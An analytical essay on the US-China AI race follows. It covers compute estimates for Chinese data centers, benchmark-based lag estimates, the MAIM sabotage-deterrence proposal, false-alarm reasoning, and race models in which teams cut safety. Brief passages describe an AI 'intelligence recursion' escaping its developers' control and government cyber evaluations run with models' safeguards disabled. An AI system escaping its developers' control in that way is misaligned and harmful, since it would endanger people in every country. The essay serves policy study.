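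Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, which it puts at 170 megawatts, that gives a range of about 121 to 238 megawatts. If Epoch AI is right about the chips, the site has the equivalent of 58,000 to 113,000 H100s. A mistake about the chips or the number of occupied racks could widen that range. Xataka reports that the substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Either could support 170 megawatts, but the site may not use that much.

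The method has been accurate in some checks and badly wrong in at least one. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. To decide when a building has opened, its analysts look for parked cars, water vapor and the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images.

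An estimate with this much error can still settle some questions. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. An error of 1.4 times in either direction would make that 5 or 10 percent, still a small fraction. Similarly, Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-speed memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

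National totals are harder to estimate because Epoch AI's database is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing, but the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI also often can't tell who uses a site. For example, its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another data center in Inner Mongolia, which has more computing power than Horinger, and says that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at the site.

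### Was DeepSeek's R1 a surprise?

An analyst who judged models by the computing power used to train them would have badly underrated R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a fifth as many calculations as training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Yet R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, while the first version of GPT-4 scored 126. Grok 3, which the American company xAI announced a month after R1, took nearly 90 times as much computing to train as R1, and the version Epoch AI tested also scored 139. R1 probably did so well with so little computing partly because DeepSeek trained it to reason at length before answering.

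R1 shocked investors, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted in AI Frontiers. The Cipher Brief inferred that American intelligence agencies had not warned them. That may be right, but officials who ignore a warning can also be surprised.

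Much of the evidence was public before January. DeepSeek had offered a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed paper on V3's training. The paper put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and said that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many commentators had underestimated DeepSeek, and they later underestimated its spending by treating the figure as the whole cost of building R1.

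Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that V3 was a more important innovation than R1 and should already have made people take notice, and that R1 fitted an expected trend of falling costs. He had a reason to play R1 down, because he was defending controls on chip exports to China, which R1's success seemed to discredit. But he was right that anyone could have examined V3. The public record suggests that inattention explains the surprise at least as much as secrecy does, although nobody outside DeepSeek could have known exactly how good R1 would be.

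The reaction to DeepSeek's next major model, V4, was much calmer. Council on Foreign Relations analysts wrote in 2026 that V4 was not competitive with the best American models and gave no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

### How far behind is China?

Most published estimates put China's best models three to eight months behind America's. They come from Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress, government testers and DeepSeek, which gave its own estimate in a technical paper that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

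| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best Chinese and American models since 2023, on many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models from any country since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models, on cyber tests only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
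| DeepSeek | V4 and the best models of its time | About 3 to 6 months |
| Institute for Progress | Leading Chinese and American models | About 6.5 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's assessments. On a mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96 percent. Both tests were too easy to show much of a gap. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's statistical model, which combines all the results, implies that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving.

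CAISI is a US government body testing a rival country's model, but it took some sensible precautions. It committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running V4 properly. Chinese officials still cannot inspect its private tests, so they may trust the larger estimate less than US officials do.

Analysts also have to convert a gap in scores into months, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that irregular release dates make this difficult. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That put it above GPT-5 (150.0), which was more than eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. Its lag could therefore be put at five months or at more than eight. The uncertainty range for Kimi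 K2.6, from 148 to 159, includes both American scores.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shows that the lag can vary even within one test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. That was close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it.

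K3 did worse at writing programs that exploit software flaws. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing K3 with those models' underlying capabilities rather than with the versions customers could buy.

The estimates also differ on the trend. AISI found Chinese models' lag in cyber ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the overall American lead might be growing. Both could be right, because AISI matched the Chinese models with American ones released before the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

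Some comparisons report a gap in scores instead of a lag in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, or near parity. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, explains that the figure came from ratings on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. A percentage gap between such ratings means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. A company can learn something about its customers from that preference, but it is very weak evidence of which country could break into the other's networks.

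Officials are usually less precise than any of these sources. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. In November 2026 President Trump claimed a large American lead but gave no figure.

Part of the gap may depend on how much Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Heffernan reports an Institute for Progress calculation that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training computing would be worth a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the weakness of Moonshot's K3 at cyberattacks. China's embassy said accusations that Moonshot had copied American models were unfounded.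 The 13-month figure is also uncertain because it assumes a steady relation between computing and capability, and R1 and Grok 3 show that this relation can be loose.

All these comparisons use models that developers released or let others test. The real American lead is larger than the published one if American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if Chinese companies keep theirs private for longer.

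### Open models and closed models

The two governments have different evidence about each other's progress. Leading Chinese companies often publish the weights of their models, while leading American companies usually don't. CAISI could therefore test V4 Pro without DeepSeek's cooperation, but Chinese testers can't do the same with GPT-6 Astra. They can buy access to some American products, with the safeguards on, and read what OpenAI, ARC Prize or AISI publishes.

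China can probably learn more about how American companies build their models than the United States can learn about Chinese companies. Epoch AI can often find American building and air-quality permits online, which may list a data center's generators, floor plans and owner. For the Chinese site at Horinger, it had to rely more on satellite images and local government announcements. AI Frontiers considers security at American laboratories "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate. If so, Chinese intelligence may learn about an American model before its release, while American analysts may know little about a Chinese model until they can download it.

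American analysts could quickly lose their best source of evidence, the published weights of Chinese models. Some Chinese models are already closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which the company offered only through an online interface. If DeepSeek and Moonshot also stopped publishing weights, American officials would have to guess whether the companies had built something they wanted to hide or just wanted customers to pay.

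Chinese analysts can test few of the claims that American companies make, so they might dismiss a real advance as marketing or believe an exaggerated claim. There is little public evidence of which mistake they make more often.

### Is China's leadership racing to AGI?

Even if Washington knew exactly how capable every Chinese model was, it could still misjudge what China's leaders wanted to do. A country six months behind may be trying desperately to build AGI first, or it may be content to follow and concentrate on using AI in its factories.

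Some evidence supports the first view. China's 2017 national plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and AI Frontiers notes that Chinese policy has tended toward acceleration. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. That phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest aim, so an American analyst could read the Politburo's statement as a plan for AGI or as support for better chatbots.

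Chinese policy since then has emphasized practical uses. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents by people and businesses, rising to more than 90 percent by 2030, but no target for reaching AGI. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that more of China's influential people than America's, as a share, seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He adds that if the doubters are wrong, an American breakthrough could catch China by surprise. These doubts are evidence against a race today, but a sufficiently impressive American model could quickly dispel them.

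Spending is harder to interpret. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for China's major companies. The gap could mean that China is not racing, or that its companies can't buy enough good chips. DeepSeek's plan to use Huawei chips only for inference has the same two explanations, since Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training.

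eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Chinese experts were cautious in January about the country's chances of pulling ahead. Their caution is evidence about China's capability more than its aims, because people can doubt that they will win a race and still be running in it.

Several American companies openly aim to build AGI, and Chinese officials may mistake this aim for government policy, just as American officials may mistake Liang's ambitions for Xi Jinping's. A founder's goal does not show what the founder's government would fund or what risks it would accept.

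Better evidence about China's aims might come from how its companies use chips when they are less scarce. ServerNews reports that since January Washington has been willing to consider applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. If Chinese companies obtained large numbers of H200s and still used most of them to serve customers, that would be evidence against a race to AGI. A government decision to direct the chips into a single training project would be strong evidence of one. But American analysts would need to know how the companies were using the chips, which they can't learn from sales records or satellite images.

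## What happens to deterrence when progress cannot be seen?

Mistakes about a rival's AI affect deterrence in two ways. Suppose Washington wants to deter an attack on Taiwan with AI it already has, perhaps by threatening to shut down Chinese military networks. For the threat to deter Beijing, Beijing has to believe that the AI exists and works. If Beijing is skeptical, Washington can show it some evidence, but may lose part of its advantage by doing so.

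Suppose Washington wants to deter Beijing from building an AI system that could dominate other countries. Washington has to know how far along Beijing is, because it can't stop a project it hasn't noticed. Beijing has good reason to hide the project, and Washington can't fix that by demonstrating its own AI.

A government that wanted to keep a rival from getting the bomb learned from a nuclear test that it had failed, though by then it was too late to prevent it. A government trying to keep a rival from developing an AI capability might not learn that it had failed, because AI has no equivalent public test.

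### The case for threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

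If only one state had superintelligence, it might design new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its promises of restraint would not reassure them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be comforted by American assurances that the technology was for peaceful purposes.

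They think the most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow until rivals could not catch up. The developers might also lose control of these systems, which would threaten their country's allies as well as its enemies.

Other states would therefore want to stop the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. Frontier AI depends on data centers that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A rival could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go on to missile strikes. A state that expected these attacks would have little reason to attempt a recursion.

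MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises it, and they want governments to make the threats less dangerous. They recommend that rivals tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centers away from cities, and develop ways to verify what the other side is doing.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which is easy to detect. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it threatens to act before its rival has done any harm, so it has to judge how close the rival is to a dangerous AI capability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. But inspectors could measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and an AI laboratory has no comparable material to measure.

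### What the watchers could miss

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold finds four problems with relying on observation in his AI Frontiers essay, the most detailed criticism of MAIM on this point. One is that analysts may watch the wrong things, since chips and data centers reveal little about better algorithms, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Another is that analysts may be too slow. If progress comes in bursts, a company could make a breakthrough and start using it before foreign analysts understood it.

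Analysts would also have to watch many places at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, and there are more in Europe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect AI-assisted verification to help if development becomes more dispersed, but Arnold points out that the tools don't exist yet.

The last problem he raises is that spying can cause a crisis. A spy who copies a laboratory's files to assess its progress can also pass them to developers at home, and the victim can't tell which purpose the spy had. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying on each other's weapons, but a satellite photograph of a missile base did not help anyone build a missile.

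Arnold also expects governments to spread false information to make their AI look weaker than it is. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force because he hoped to gain from American fear, but under MAIM a state that frightens its rivals risks sabotage. A Chinese analyst might still take an American company's marketing claim about AGI as a warning, while the developers of the project that most warranted concern disclosed nothing.

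Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They are largely right, because a frightened government can attack without a doctrine, but a doctrine can change how much evidence the government thinks it needs before attacking.

### An alarm that is usually false

A sensible government could end up attacking a rival that was probably harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is near a decisive threshold. Its intelligence agencies raise an alarm 80 percent of the time when the rival is near, and 20 percent of the time when it isn't.

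In 1,000 situations like this, the rival would be near the threshold in 50, and the agencies would raise the alarm in 40 of them. They would also raise it in 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 alarms would be correct, so the probability that the rival is near after an alarm is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

Suppose also that the government loses 10 points by sabotaging the rival, and that sabotage always averts a loss of 100 points if the rival is near. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the probability that the rival is near is above 10 percent. The government therefore attacks after the alarm, even though about five in six alarms are false. People make a similar choice when they leave a building because a smoke detector has gone off, but leaving a building doesn't hurt anyone, whereas a sabotaged country may retaliate.

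Now suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, which is closer to what one would expect of a detector for large nuclear explosions. The agencies would raise about 41 alarms in 1,000 situations, and 40 would be correct, so the probability that any given alarm is correct would be about 98 percent.

The risk of escalation can reverse the first decision. If there is a 10 percent chance that sabotage starts a fight in which the attacker loses another 100 points, the expected loss from attacking rises from 10 to 20 points. The government should attack only if the probability is above 20 percent, so it ignores the unreliable alarm but still acts on the reliable one.

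| Expected cost of attacking, including escalation | Attacking pays above | With 20% false alarms | With 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Attacks even without an alarm | Attacks even without an alarm |
| 10 | 10% | Attacks after an alarm | Attacks after an alarm |
| 20 | 20% | Never attacks | Attacks after an alarm |
| 50 | 50% | Never attacks | Attacks after an alarm |
| 100 | No probability is high enough | Never attacks | Never attacks |

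In the top row, sabotage does the government so little harm that it attacks even when its agencies have noticed nothing, because there is still about a 1 percent chance that they have missed something. Covert cyberattacks may come close to this. In the bottom row, an attack does the government as much harm as the loss it would prevent, which might be true of missile strikes on a nuclear power. Better intelligence changes the decision only between these extremes.

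The table also assumes that sabotage always works. If it worked only half the time, each threshold would double, and a government facing a cost of 10 would no longer act on the unreliable alarm.

In September 1983 Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), he knew that the system had glitches and that the Soviets had rushed it into service only months earlier. He also reasoned that a real American attack would involve many more missiles. Ground radar could have confirmed an attack within minutes. Someone judging an alarm about AI would have no settled idea of what a real breakthrough looks like, and perhaps no independent way to confirm one.

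The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of mistaken fears about Iraqi weapons. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program. AI chips have many more innocent uses than those tubes did.

### Breakthroughs that raise no alarm

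Reducing false alarms does not reduce missed breakthroughs. In the illustration, the agencies miss 10 of the 50 rivals that are near the threshold, and they still miss the same 10 when the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent.

The agencies could miss fewer real cases by raising the alarm on weaker evidence. Suppose this let them catch 95 percent of real cases but raised the false-alarm rate to 50 percent. The chance that an alarm was real would then be only 9 percent. If attacking meant a loss of 10, the government would stop acting on alarms and be less protected than before the change.

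Analysts who miss one danger can also become too quick to see another. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than American intelligence had realized. That embarrassment probably made analysts more willing to believe the worst about Iraq in 2002.

The more a government thinks it would lose from a rival's breakthrough, the more it fears missing one. If it valued that loss at 1,000 points instead of 100, and expected to lose 10 points by attacking, an attack would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a breakthrough was above 1 percent. It would then attack even when its agencies had raised no alarm. Arnold reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. A superpower that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or attack, and if it thinks the alternative to attacking is permanent domination by its rival, it may see retaliation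 as the smaller danger.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter as much as their spies' reports. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND study found that the race for advanced AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This puts researchers who brief officials in an awkward position. Officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy are unlikely to start a war over it, but they may also ignore warning signs of a real superintelligence.

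Arnold fears a further spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. Schelling described the same danger for nuclear bombers, where the side that struck first could destroy the bombers that would otherwise have attacked it. The incentive to strike first is weaker for AI. If the United States wrecked a Chinese data center, China would still have its missiles and hackers, so the United States would be no safer from sabotage. Striking first would protect the attacker only if the data center was running the AI that the rival meant to attack with.

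### Would the threat restrain anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined MAIM for the RAND Corporation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the paper's main objection, that even a credible threat might not deter. A state loses its AI program whether it halts the program itself or a rival destroys it, so it may as well keep going and hope the program survives.

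Suppose a state that races toward the threshold sets off an alarm 80 percent of the time, so it has a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed. If giving up means losing the program for certain, racing is the better choice unless sabotage would do more harm than losing the program. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a similar objection. He doubts that an attack would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* holds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalize anyone who crosses it.

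Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can keep developing AI as long as they avoid the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion. A state that insisted on a recursion would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would leave less for research, and rivals would learn its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. This reply holds only if outsiders can tell a recursion from ordinary AI development, which is hard when a company automates its research gradually.

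False alarms weaken the threat as well as making it more dangerous. In the illustration, a state that stays well away from the threshold still sets off an alarm 20 percent of the time. If its rival attacks after every alarm, racing raises the risk of attack from 20 to 80 percent. With the more reliable detector, the risk would rise from almost zero to 80 percent, so a state would gain more by holding back.

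The RAND commentary also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotaging it is self-defense. They expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they come to understand the stakes. But if governments accept sabotage more, the attacker loses less by it, and the table shows that an attacker with less to lose needs less evidence. A state attacked while only building a cloud service would not see the attack as self-defense.

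Starting with mild measures would limit the harm from such mistakes and give the victim a chance to explain itself. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that early sabotage could also signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. Yet they argue elsewhere that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. If the rival's engineers mistake sabotage for a software bug, it delays their work without signaling anything.

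Critics have also asked how MAIM could work without precise red lines. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and the researcher Oscar Delaney, contrasts MAIM with MAD, where a nuclear attack was a clear line. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. Vague threats can deter. However, Americans would notice a blackout, but they might never learn that a Chinese company had automated its research.

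One might hope that the danger of losing control of AI would restrain both sides without any threats. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In a simplified version of his model, whichever state deploys AGI first causes a disaster with probability *d*, and the disaster costs each state *D*. If there is no disaster, the first state wins a prize worth *W* and the other gets nothing. The expected payoffs are:

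Deploying first: (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*

Letting the rival deploy first: −*dD*

The difference is (1 − *d*)*W*, which does not depend on the size of the disaster because the state suffers it either way. A state would therefore rather deploy first however bad the disaster would be, even when both states would be better off if neither deployed.

This result depends on each state being sure that the other will deploy if it doesn't. If both might wait, waiting could prevent the disaster, so the size of the disaster affects their decisions again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to race at all, and both can hold back if they expect the harm from misaligned AI to exceed the winner's gain. A state that can't see whether its rival is waiting will find it hard to know whether its own waiting could prevent the disaster.

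### Will there be time to notice?

How much this matters depends partly on how fast AI improves. Abecassis worries that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, also thinks China would probably have time to notice an American breakthrough, because progress so far has been fairly steady.

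More time helps because analysts can check again. Suppose the agencies in the illustration raise an alarm and then make a second, independent check that is no more reliable than the first. If the second check also raises an alarm, the probability that the rival is near rises from 17 to 46 percent; otherwise it drops back to 5 percent. A government that has time to wait for the second check will attack far fewer harmless rivals.

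Two checks may not be independent. A large chip order could worry both the analysts who track imports and those who study satellite images of data centers, but they would be reacting to the same purchase. A slow recursion also gives little warning if nobody outside the company knows it has started. Delaney notes that the United States could also expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, so that China never saw a clear reason to intervene.

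Progress can also be too slow for MAIM to matter. If China could keep up by copying American advances or stealing models, the United States would never gain a decisive lead, and China would not need sabotage. MAIM therefore applies best when progress is fast enough to give one side a dangerous lead but slow enough for the other side to notice before that happens.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is the leader. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are personal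 judgments, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39 percent.

### Why nuclear powers might hold back

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either the United States or China would readily attack the other's AI program. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined program, and although missile strikes on data centers might do more, Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

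History offers some reason to doubt that a state would attack a rival's superintelligence project. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969. Neither country attacked, although both had much clearer evidence of what China was building than anyone is likely to have about superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues still think an attack is possible. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed, and a government might accept a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so the AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to turn into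 war.

If nuclear-armed states hesitate most when evidence of a rival's AI progress is weakest, that hesitation should prevent many attacks based on false alarms. But it may also keep a state from responding to a real breakthrough until it is obvious, when sabotage may no longer work.

A state can also misjudge its own position. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, a situation Fearon described in his explanation of war.

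Fearon is less worried than many about what superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that nuclear powers could protect their forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If leaders believed him, they would fear a breakthrough less and have less reason to attack. But they may not believe him, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming attack could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis.

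### Preparing for a breakthrough one might miss

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They would make the US AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

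In the illustration, resilience reduces the loss that a rival's breakthrough would cause. If better defenses cut that loss from 100 points to 50, an attack that loses the government 10 points would be worthwhile only if the probability of a breakthrough were above 20 percent, and the government could safely ignore the unreliable alarm. Better defenses would also help if the agencies missed the breakthrough, whereas a threat of sabotage does nothing about a project that nobody has noticed.

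A government can prepare in this way without knowing how advanced its rival's AI is, but it has to guess what that AI will be able to do. It can repair software and keep its nuclear command systems off the internet, but it can't easily prepare for a weapon that nobody has invented yet, which rapid AI research might produce. Defensive work can also look threatening to a rival. If the United States moved its data centers underground to protect them from sabotage, China might conclude that the United States was getting ready to race.

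## Would knowing more about each other make an AI race safer?

More information could ease such suspicions, but it could also make the race more dangerous. If Washington could see that no Chinese laboratory was near a breakthrough, it would have less reason to fear one. But a state that learns its rival is just behind may hurry, and may then take less care with a technology that could harm everyone.

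### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and every value is equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = capability − safety

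The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

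The model has three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. In each condition, the teams settle on safety levels where no team would gain by changing only its own level.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2 both choose complete safety if they know nothing. A team that cut its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, so it would gain nothing.

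If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. Weak teams take more risk, because they would win only against another weak team. The average risk of disaster is 33 percent.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5. The follower drops all precautions and scores 1.5, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to avoid being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. If each team knew only its own capability, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.8 and win with a risk of 20 percent. With capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4, public knowledge instead lowers the risk from 20 percent to zero, because the leader can take full precautions and still win.

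Averaged over all possible pairs, public knowledge raises the risk to 42 percent. The formulas give these results for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

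When *µ* is 4, capability matters more than corner-cutting and every risk is lower, but the danger is nearly three times as high under public knowledge as under private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private knowledge the winner takes large risks only if all the teams are weak, which is rare, whereas under public knowledge this happens whenever the top two are close. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower, as the fourth row shows.

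The paper's conclusion that teams would be "better off not knowing" is strongest for teams that don't even know their own capability. That was a fair description of AI research in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers today can test their own models, though imperfectly, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns, where the answer varies.

### Adding luck

In that model the highest score always wins, but research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model for a race between two states and added luck. If one state's score exceeds the other's by *L*, its chance of winning is:

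*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*))

In the model, *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are equally capable and one cuts its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52.5 percent if *m* is 1, to 65 percent if *m* is 6, and to more than 99 percent if *m* is 50. Cutting safety is therefore much more tempting in a decisive race. If two states have an enmity of 1 and know they are equally capable, the model's equations imply that they will choose complete safety when *m* is 2 or less, but a safety level of only one third when *m* is 6.

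Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, the safer condition switches when *m* is about 6. Luck reduces corner-cutting most among states that know they are close in capability, because a small lead no longer guarantees victory. Without luck, their model becomes the earlier one, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both conditions at the same enmity and *µ*. Public knowledge is therefore not always much more dangerous than private knowledge, even in a very decisive race.

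Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and despite some remaining unease, the project went ahead with its first test.

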